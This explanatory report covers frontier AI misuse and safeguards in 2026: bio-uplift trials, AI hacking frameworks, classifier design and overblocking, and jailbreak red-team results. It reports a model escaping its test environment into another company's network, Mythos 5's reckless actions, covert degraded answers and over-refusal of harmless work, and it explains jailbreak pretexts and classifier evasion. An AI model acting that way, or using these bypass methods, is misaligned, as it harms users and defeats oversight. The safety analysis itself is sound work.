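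The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might meet CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

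This exercise suggests that the specialists' knowledge gave them little advantage once everyone had the model. But only six teams took part, and non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance alone. No team worked without the model, so the graders could only estimate the time it saved.

In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic found that the model seldom produced new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans, and sometimes continued with a plan after detecting a flaw in it. An expert could correct many of these errors, but a novice might not notice them. The company did not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

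### A laboratory trial with novices

A written plan is of little use to someone who lacks the laboratory skills to carry it out, such as keeping cells alive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with this physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. In the other, 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

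Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

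Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share of the AI group completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

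The result rules out a dramatic effect of those models on novices like these, but not a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the comparison depended on nine people. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A moderate effect could still matter if many people tried, or if it helped the few who came closest to succeeding.

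The models' age is a larger problem when applying the result to late 2026. Participants struggled partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and novices could not recognize these errors. A year later, Anthropic's expert reviewers listed the design of genetic constructs among Mythos 5's strengths. Other obstacles may last longer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because videos show how to handle cells.

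The trial also gives reason not to infer too much from written tests. Models already outscored experts on some biology benchmarks in 2025, but this advantage did not carry over to novices doing laboratory work. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions, compared with an expert average of 0.22, but that score alone does not show that a novice with Mythos 5 could produce a virus. Only a new trial with current models could settle that question, and Hong and colleagues say that their result should not serve as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants also had a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment without attracting attention.

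### Misuse in practice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack largely by itself. Developers originally built these frameworks for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A framework still needs a model, and the NCSC said attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

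On December 5 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned of largely automated attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Its warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), has "super intelligence" in the title instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires the term. The FBI singled out ARTEX, an open-source framework. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), criminals began abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8, but a later search found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet. Most had appeared after that date, and some belong to researchers.

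Neither agency says what share of the attacks came from jailbroken public models, open models or resold access. The NCSC names open models and resellers but does not mention jailbreaks. This suggests, but does not prove, that jailbreaks were not the main route. A victim can see the commands that reached its computers, but often not which model produced them. The FBI's advice to victims lists network addresses, file names and the speed at which new accounts appear, which help identify a framework but not the model behind it. The categories also overlap, because someone who buys resold access avoids the developer's checks on customers but may still have to get past the model's safeguards.

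Developers can see more of the misuse that occurs on their own services. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the campaign as a turning point. By Anthropic's account, the attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards partly by telling the model that it worked for a security firm and was testing defences. No company has a comparable view of people who run open models on their own machines, so the best-documented cases may involve hosted models even if most attackers use something else.

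The attacks the NCSC describes did not depend on remarkable hacking skill. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It still described an uplift, because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. A test that only checks whether a model can do something an attacker could not do before can easily miss this kind of uplift.

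This may also explain why the government's statements seem to disagree. On November 3, three weeks before the NCSC reported the marked rise, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws software companies were finding. Attackers can launch many more attacks through old passwords and badly configured systems without using the new flaws. If that is what happened, the public had not yet felt most of the danger that the exploit tests measure.

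### Accidents without an attacker

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do harm that nobody intended. If the limits on its actions fail, an agent working on a legitimate task may delete data or enter someone else's system. One documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced mainly to one of its internal models. No outside attacker was directing the model. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, it found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's production network.

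Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. The models had been instructed to attack something, so these tests are weak evidence of how often an agent would break into a system while doing office work. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's ordinary goals.

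Wide use helps developers find rare failures, but it also makes them happen regularly. Suppose an agent causes a harmful failure once in a million sessions. If users run 50 million sessions a day, the agent will cause 50 failures a day, or about 18,000 a year. If the developer limited it to vetted organisations that ran 50,000 sessions a day, it would cause about one failure every 20 days. The failure rate is hypothetical, and most of the failures would probably be minor.

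Accidents call for different precautions from misuse. Attacks depend on how many people want to attack someone, while accidents increase with all use, including use by honest customers. Vetting customers keeps out attackers but does little to make each remaining session safer. Limits on what an agent can reach, such as a separate network or required human approval for deletions, protect against both accidents and misuse.

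### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what other models and tools already pose. One argument is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives honest users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. This argument is sound within limits, since a developer cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway. The dispute over the recall of Fable 5 involved a similar comparison between models.

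How much a bypassed model adds to an attacker's means depends on which model it is compared with. Mythos 5 added little over Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's cyber tests, but only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. The gain over Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, was large. A rival developer's hosted model is an alternative for an attacker only if the attacker can bypass its safeguards. If two developers each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other's model, each is assuming that the other's safeguards fail.

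The baseline also changes over time. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, withholding a model gives defenders several months before attackers obtain its capabilities. A release may also add a great deal of harm without adding any new capability, if it lets attackers do a familiar task for a fiftieth of the cost.

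The objection to judging each model by what it adds is that small additions compound, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Once a company has released a model, its capabilities become part of what attackers can already get, so the next model appears to add less. Every developer could obey a strict limit on how much each new model may add while the total kept rising. Two competitors can take turns releasing models, each citing the other's latest as the reason its own adds little.

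A fixed baseline would show how much successive releases add in total. Developers could compare each new model with the tools available on some past date as well as with current ones, or use absolute thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, which do not change when a competitor releases a model. But a developer bound by a fixed limit may have to withhold a model whose capabilities are already widely available, losing its benefits without making anyone safer. The marginal comparison, against current tools, is therefore more useful for a single company deciding on a single release. It works badly as a rule for the whole industry because each company's baseline is the result of what all the others have released.

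## How classifiers decide what to block, and what blocking too much costs

Classifiers are the most important safeguard keeping the public from using Mythos 5's full hacking and biology skills through Fable 5. If they block too little, attackers get those skills. But blocking too much means that honest users, who vastly outnumber attackers, pay for the newest model and get an older one.

### One request through Fable 5's safeguards

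Suppose a programmer pastes the code of a program that reads image files into the Claude app and asks Fable 5 why the program keeps crashing. Fable 5 finds a memory error. The programmer's manager doubts that the error matters, so the programmer asks Fable 5 for an exploit to prove that it does.

According to Anthropic's system card, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to work out its answer. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score. This takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. While the score stays low, nothing else happens and Fable 5 answers as usual.

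The request for an exploit would probably raise the score. The probe then escalates the conversation to a larger classifier, a separate language model trained for this job, and the system combines the two verdicts. Anthropic modelled the arrangement on one that its researchers built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In that system the probe's score counted for 55% of the total and the classifier's for 45%. Say the system blocks any total above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the total is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, and the conversation continues. If the classifier gives −1, the total is 0.65 and the system blocks it. (The scores are invented, but the weights are real.)

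Either part alone would do worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, while running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computing power. In a month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe had escalated. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing power needed, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers of this type.

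The larger classifier reads the question and the answer together. Earlier versions checked them separately, and attackers exploited this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. The checks continue while the model is writing, so a block can come in the middle of a task. In ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an account of outside tests, describes the classifiers as screening each prompt before it reaches Fable 5. This description is incomplete, because the probe reads activations, which don't exist until Fable 5 has begun processing the text.

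Classifiers learn from examples. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow, and generates training conversations from it. For the cyber classifiers, it also collected forbidden exchanges, added variants that imitate jailbreaks, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Each label on these examples applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score conversations that are still going on. The image-file conversation would be labeled harmful because of how it ended, and a probe trained naively on it would learn to treat debugging as a sign of harm. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues made training depend mostly on the passages to which the probe gave the highest harm scores. During training they also averaged its score over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that a single high-scoring word would not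 be enough to flag a conversation.

What the user sees after a block depends on how they reached the model. In the app, the newest Opus model (Opus 4.8 in June) answers instead, and a notice names the model that answered. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* copies a Reddit complaint quoting a notice that Fable 5's safety measures had "flagged something in this session" and that this sometimes happens with safe conversations. A company that connects its own software to Fable 5 gets a refusal by default, with a code for the category. It can then send the request to another model or ask Anthropic to do so automatically.

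Opus 4.8 might write the programmer's exploit or refuse, since it has its own, weaker cyber safeguards. A fallback is still much better for an honest user than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's strongest public model until Fable 5 appeared. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* notes that diverted requests still count towards the customer's bill.

### Four categories of cyber use

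After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of the requests its cyber classifiers should and should not block, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a flaw into a working exploit | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
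| Benign use | Debugging, or repairing a known flaw | Allow |

Prohibited requests are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, but they include some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether a program can evade antivirus software. High-risk dual use covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. This work is legal only because the client has permitted it, and a classifier can't verify that permission.

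Work on software flaws falls into three of the categories. Repairing a simple or known flaw is benign, finding one that other available models or tools could also find is low-risk, and finding one that they would miss is high-risk. This follows from the idea of uplift, but the boundary between low-risk and high-risk is hard to enforce. It moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, and when someone requests a security review, nobody yet knows how obscure the flaws will be. A developer that wants to be sure of blocking the rare discoveries will therefore also block many routine reviews.

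Anthropic allows some searching for vulnerabilities because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix, and it tries to block exploit writing separately. It went further in September with safeguards that, according to the Fable 5.1 system card, are designed to allow the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code while blocking the same risky exchanges as before.

The classifiers don't always match the intentions described in the list. Studying malware to learn how it works is on the benign list, but Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Both tasks require working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and a classifier may not reliably distinguish them. Log analysis and incident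 response are also on the benign list, but commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff with that work in July.

### The safety margin

A classifier gives each request a score, and its developer chooses the score at which to block. A developer that considered blocking a harmless request as bad as allowing a harmful one would set the threshold where a request is equally likely to be either. Anthropic sets it much lower, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. The probably harmless requests blocked as a result make up the safety margin, which Anthropic says it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less harmful, because someone who gets only slightly past the threshold will reach material that was probably harmless anyway.

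The downside of a wide margin is easy to underestimate because attacks are rare. In an example with invented numbers, users send 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 99 | 99.9 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
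| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |

Even with the narrow margin, a blocked request is almost certainly harmless. The classifier wrongly blocks only a small percentage of harmless requests, but these outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Widening the margin stops 0.9 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 222,000 for each extra harmful request stopped.

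Whether the wider margin is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. If a wrongful block costs the user 10 cents in lost time and quality, the wider margin costs $20,000 a day, which is justified if the extra harmful requests it blocks would each have done more than about $22,000 of damage on average. If a wrongful block costs $5 because an engineer loses several minutes, the break-even point rises to about $1.1 million. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100,000, which justifies the wider margin in the 10-cent case but not in the $5 case. A fallback can therefore justify a wider margin than outright refusals would, because it lowers the cost of each wrongful block.

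The figure of 0.9 requests a day may also understate the value of the wider margin, which reduces the harmful requests that get through from one a day to one every ten days. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success against the narrow-margin classifier and about a 10% chance against the wide-margin one. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again and one that works may keep working. But the argument for a wide margin is mainly about people who keep trying, and a count of blocked requests doesn't distinguish them from other users.

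Moving the blocking threshold to let through fewer harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones, and vice versa. To reduce both kinds of mistake, a developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes new examples, retraining and testing. Anthropic chose to launch with a wide safety margin and do much of that work afterwards.

### How much Fable 5 blocked

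At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate in the Sonnet 4.5 trial was much lower, at 0.05%, but that system covered only weapons of mass destruction, and its rate was measured per exchange, not per session. If each request has a 0.25% chance of triggering a block, a session of 20 requests has almost a 5% chance of at least one block.

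Outside testers found higher fallback rates on some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. The rate was 2% on its test of office work. These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because the index contains far more graduate-level science than ordinary conversations do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects further results from Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, and from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents.

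| Work measured | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| User sessions at launch | under 5% |
| Office-work tasks | 2% |
| Tasks in the Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Terminal-Bench programming trials | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam tasks | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

An average over all users is a poor measure of how much refusals affect any one of them. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a wrong answer, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A chemist could hardly use the model, even though an accountant might never notice the classifiers.

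The safeguards' effect on programming also varied with the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real repairs to open-source software, Anthropic reports 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Fable 5, so the safeguards barely lowered the score. On Terminal-Bench, where the model works through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Diverting a fifth of the trials removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Perhaps the classifiers intervened mostly on tasks where Mythos 5 was furthest ahead, but the test has only 89 different tasks, so chance could explain part of the difference.

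Overblocking was worst in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this on the grounds that medicines and poisons can be closely related. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

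The 85% figure counts fallbacks rather than mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate. Readers can therefore see how honest users benefited from the change, but not whether the classifier now misses more dangerous requests.

False positives for programmers increased in July, then probably became less common with Fable 5.1. When Fable 5 returned in July after the recall, Anthropic added a classifier to satisfy the government. It stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic admitted that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, without saying how many more. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which should have removed some of these blocks. In September, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4%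 of Fable 5.1's output on its index. The earlier figure for Fable 5 was 8%, but that counted every task with a fallback, even if Fable 5 had done most of the work. The rate probably fell, though these two figures can't show by how much.

How much users lost in each fallback also changed as the older models improved. By August, Fable 5's biology fallbacks went to Claude Opus 5. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62 on its index, so a diverted user lost little on the kinds of work the index covers. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also answers biology and chemistry questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. Fable 5.1 scored 66, which made fallbacks a significant disadvantage again.

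### Complaints from users

Security researchers objected within days of the launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes one who wrote that "even asking for a code review" set off the safeguards. In a complaint that OffSeq copied, a Reddit user said that Fable 5 passed all their questions to Opus 4.8, although they were doing ordinary software security research. The user suspected that Anthropic was trying to sell subscriptions by advertising skills its customers couldn't use.

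Some of the blocks were hard to justify as caution. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". A greeting is nowhere near the boundary between attack and defence, so a malfunction is a better explanation for that block than a wide safety margin. Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" had triggered a biology warning. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz, who considered Fable 5 the best model available, wrote that the range of blocked biology questions was sometimes comically broad.

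In July, the complaints came from programmers working close to the hardware. *False Positives* reports that developers using C, C++ and Rust had particular trouble, and that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could trigger a fallback. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that many programs contain. If the reports are right, the classifier was giving too much weight to particular words.

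These anecdotes can't show how often Fable 5 blocked harmless work, because people whose requests went through had no reason to file a bug report. They do show particular mistakes that Anthropic could correct, which an average rate would not.

Anthropic replied that it had expected the problem and accepted it. It said that building more precise biology safeguards first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and it promised to reduce false positives after launch. The August and September changes suggest that it meant this, although the July classifier had increased false positives. Matt Suiche, a security specialist at the startup Tolmo, told Franceschi-Bicchierai that it was better to catch too many people at first and relax the rules later. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

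The reply is reasonable for most users, who got a better model sooner. It is less satisfying for security researchers, because the model improved most in their field and the classifiers blocked their access to that improvement. Anthropic recommended that they use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved professionals fewer restrictions. Franceschi-Bicchierai notes that OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

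### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also screens for dangerous biology in two stages, but it divides the work between them differently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that only determines whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a system that uses more compute examines the content. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of an attempted jailbreak from the start.

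A topic filter has a simpler task, and an attacker may find it harder to hide the subject of a conversation than a bad intention. Its disadvantage is that it sends every student's question about cells to the second stage. This uses more of OpenAI's computing time but need not affect the student if the second stage classifies the question as harmless.

At launch, Fable 5's biology safeguards had much the same effect as a topic filter with no second check, since requests usually lost access to the model just for being about biology. After the August update, the subject alone was no longer enough. Finding out which company's design blocks fewer harmless requests would require running both on the same traffic.

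### Blocks that protect Anthropic's business

Cyber and biology blocks cost Anthropic customers. Two of its other blocks hinder its competitors, which makes its motives harder to judge.

Anthropic uses classifiers to try to stop distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. A rival can ask Fable 5 a very large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, gaining much of the ability without doing the original research. When the classifiers detect this, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the rival can copy only a weaker model. Anthropic says it had found large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and that copies could spread near-frontier abilities without suitable safeguards. This is a real safety argument, because Anthropic's classifiers protect only the models it hosts, not copies. But Anthropic would have a commercial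 reason to block distillation even if it had no safety concerns.

The other block covers the development of frontier language models, including the systems that train them across many computers and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. In its system card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose AI may be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it is uncertain how serious this risk is. It also cites the block when assessing whether a misaligned model might sabotage another developer's research, because the block gives such developers less reason to use Fable 5 for that work.

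At launch, users could not see this block. Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer under its own name instead of refusing or passing the request to another model, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. In the card, Anthropic describes the method as changing the model's capabilities while it runs. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic investigated these as possible signs of distress in the model but found no increase in such signs in the version it launched.

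Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, said the policy of "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The next day, June 10, Goldman reported that Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the block visible. The June 11 revision of the system card describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

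A hidden block can be harder to get around than a visible refusal, because a user who gets a poor answer may not realise the request was blocked and so may not try rephrasing it. But a hidden block does much more damage when the classifier is wrong, because the user may unknowingly build on a sabotaged answer for weeks. A user who sees a fallback can try again, switch to another model or complain, and complaints help the developer find its mistakes. Although only a small share of traffic was affected, anyone working on AI who got a bad answer had to wonder whether it was deliberate. Outside testers would have had the same problem, since they would have had no log showing which results to set aside.

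Making the block visible answered these objections but not the complaint about concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic continued to use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others. He said the frontier keeps advancing and one company gets further ahead. Anthropic's reasoning holds only if the developers it slows down are more dangerous than Anthropic, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and harms humanity overall. His objection applies equally to the visible block, which still stops outside researchers from using Fable 5 to help build frontier models.

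## How long safeguards hold under attack, and how misuse is caught afterwards

Blocks that frustrate honest users are justified only if they also stop people determined to get past them. Developers therefore attack their own safeguards before a launch and invite outsiders to do the same. Some testers have broken a model's safeguards within hours, while others have spent more than a thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Much of this difference comes from how the tests work.

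### What counts as a break

In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, bounty hunters tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that got harmful answers to at least six questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability", and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight.

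Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak in the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The vulnerability worked on six of the eight questions, so it may count as a universal jailbreak by that definition.

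The same researchers tested three earlier designs in much the same way.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
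| Probe, then a classifier (Sonnet 4.5) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The rates fall from row to row, but the counts are small. If the newest system were exactly as weak as the one in the third row, 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%. So the improvement over the oldest system is probably real, but the last drop in the rate could easily be luck.

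The zero in the third row also covers only the bounty programme. Expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks for that system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find such jailbreaks is weak evidence that a more skilled group would also fail.

Attacks that bypass a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker may therefore get a weaker model than the one the developer tested. But the damage varies by attack, so a patient attacker can look for one that does even less.

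### Results on public models

Government testers have had more success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, a 42-fold increase. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison.

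More capable models were not reliably harder to break, so a developer cannot rely on greater capability alone to make its next model more resistant to attack. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributed the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. CNAS links this speed to an attack method AISI had developed in February, which made jailbreaks easier to find. Anthropic's January results predate that method, so the same 1,736 hours might produce more breaks today.

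Fable 5's safeguards held out longer, though how much longer depends on the task. According to CNAS's account of the system card, AISI bypassed them for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to agentic work within days. At launch, Anthropic described AISI's result as progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said that no outside organisation had found one for long agentic tasks. Both accounts can be true if the bypass worked on some multi-step tasks but not on long ones. A separate bug bounty, in which outside researchers report weaknesses for a reward, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

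Anthropic also had an automated attacker spend up to 400 turns on each of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public Claude models, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on complex, realistic tasks. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This is good evidence that the model resists people who copy published jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a team that develops its own.

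OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before the July launch. The new cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's account by the security company Penligent, says AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and apparently left the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported.

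The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, look better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the work, as the company's criteria required. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI also ran its own searches, with added access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal rules. These found new jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, and the company added mitigations for them.

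SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards on a fixed set of requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests that should have been refused still got a substantive answer, though the danger of such answers can vary widely.

| Model tested | Testers | Time | Outcome |
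|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty hunters | 1,736 hours in total | One attack answered at least six of eight weapons questions; none answered all |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal cyber jailbreak, including agentic tasks |
| Fable 5 | AISI | Hours to days | Single exchanges within hours, agentic work within days; none universal for long tasks |
| Fable 5 | Bounty hunters | Over 1,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
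| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Some within hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
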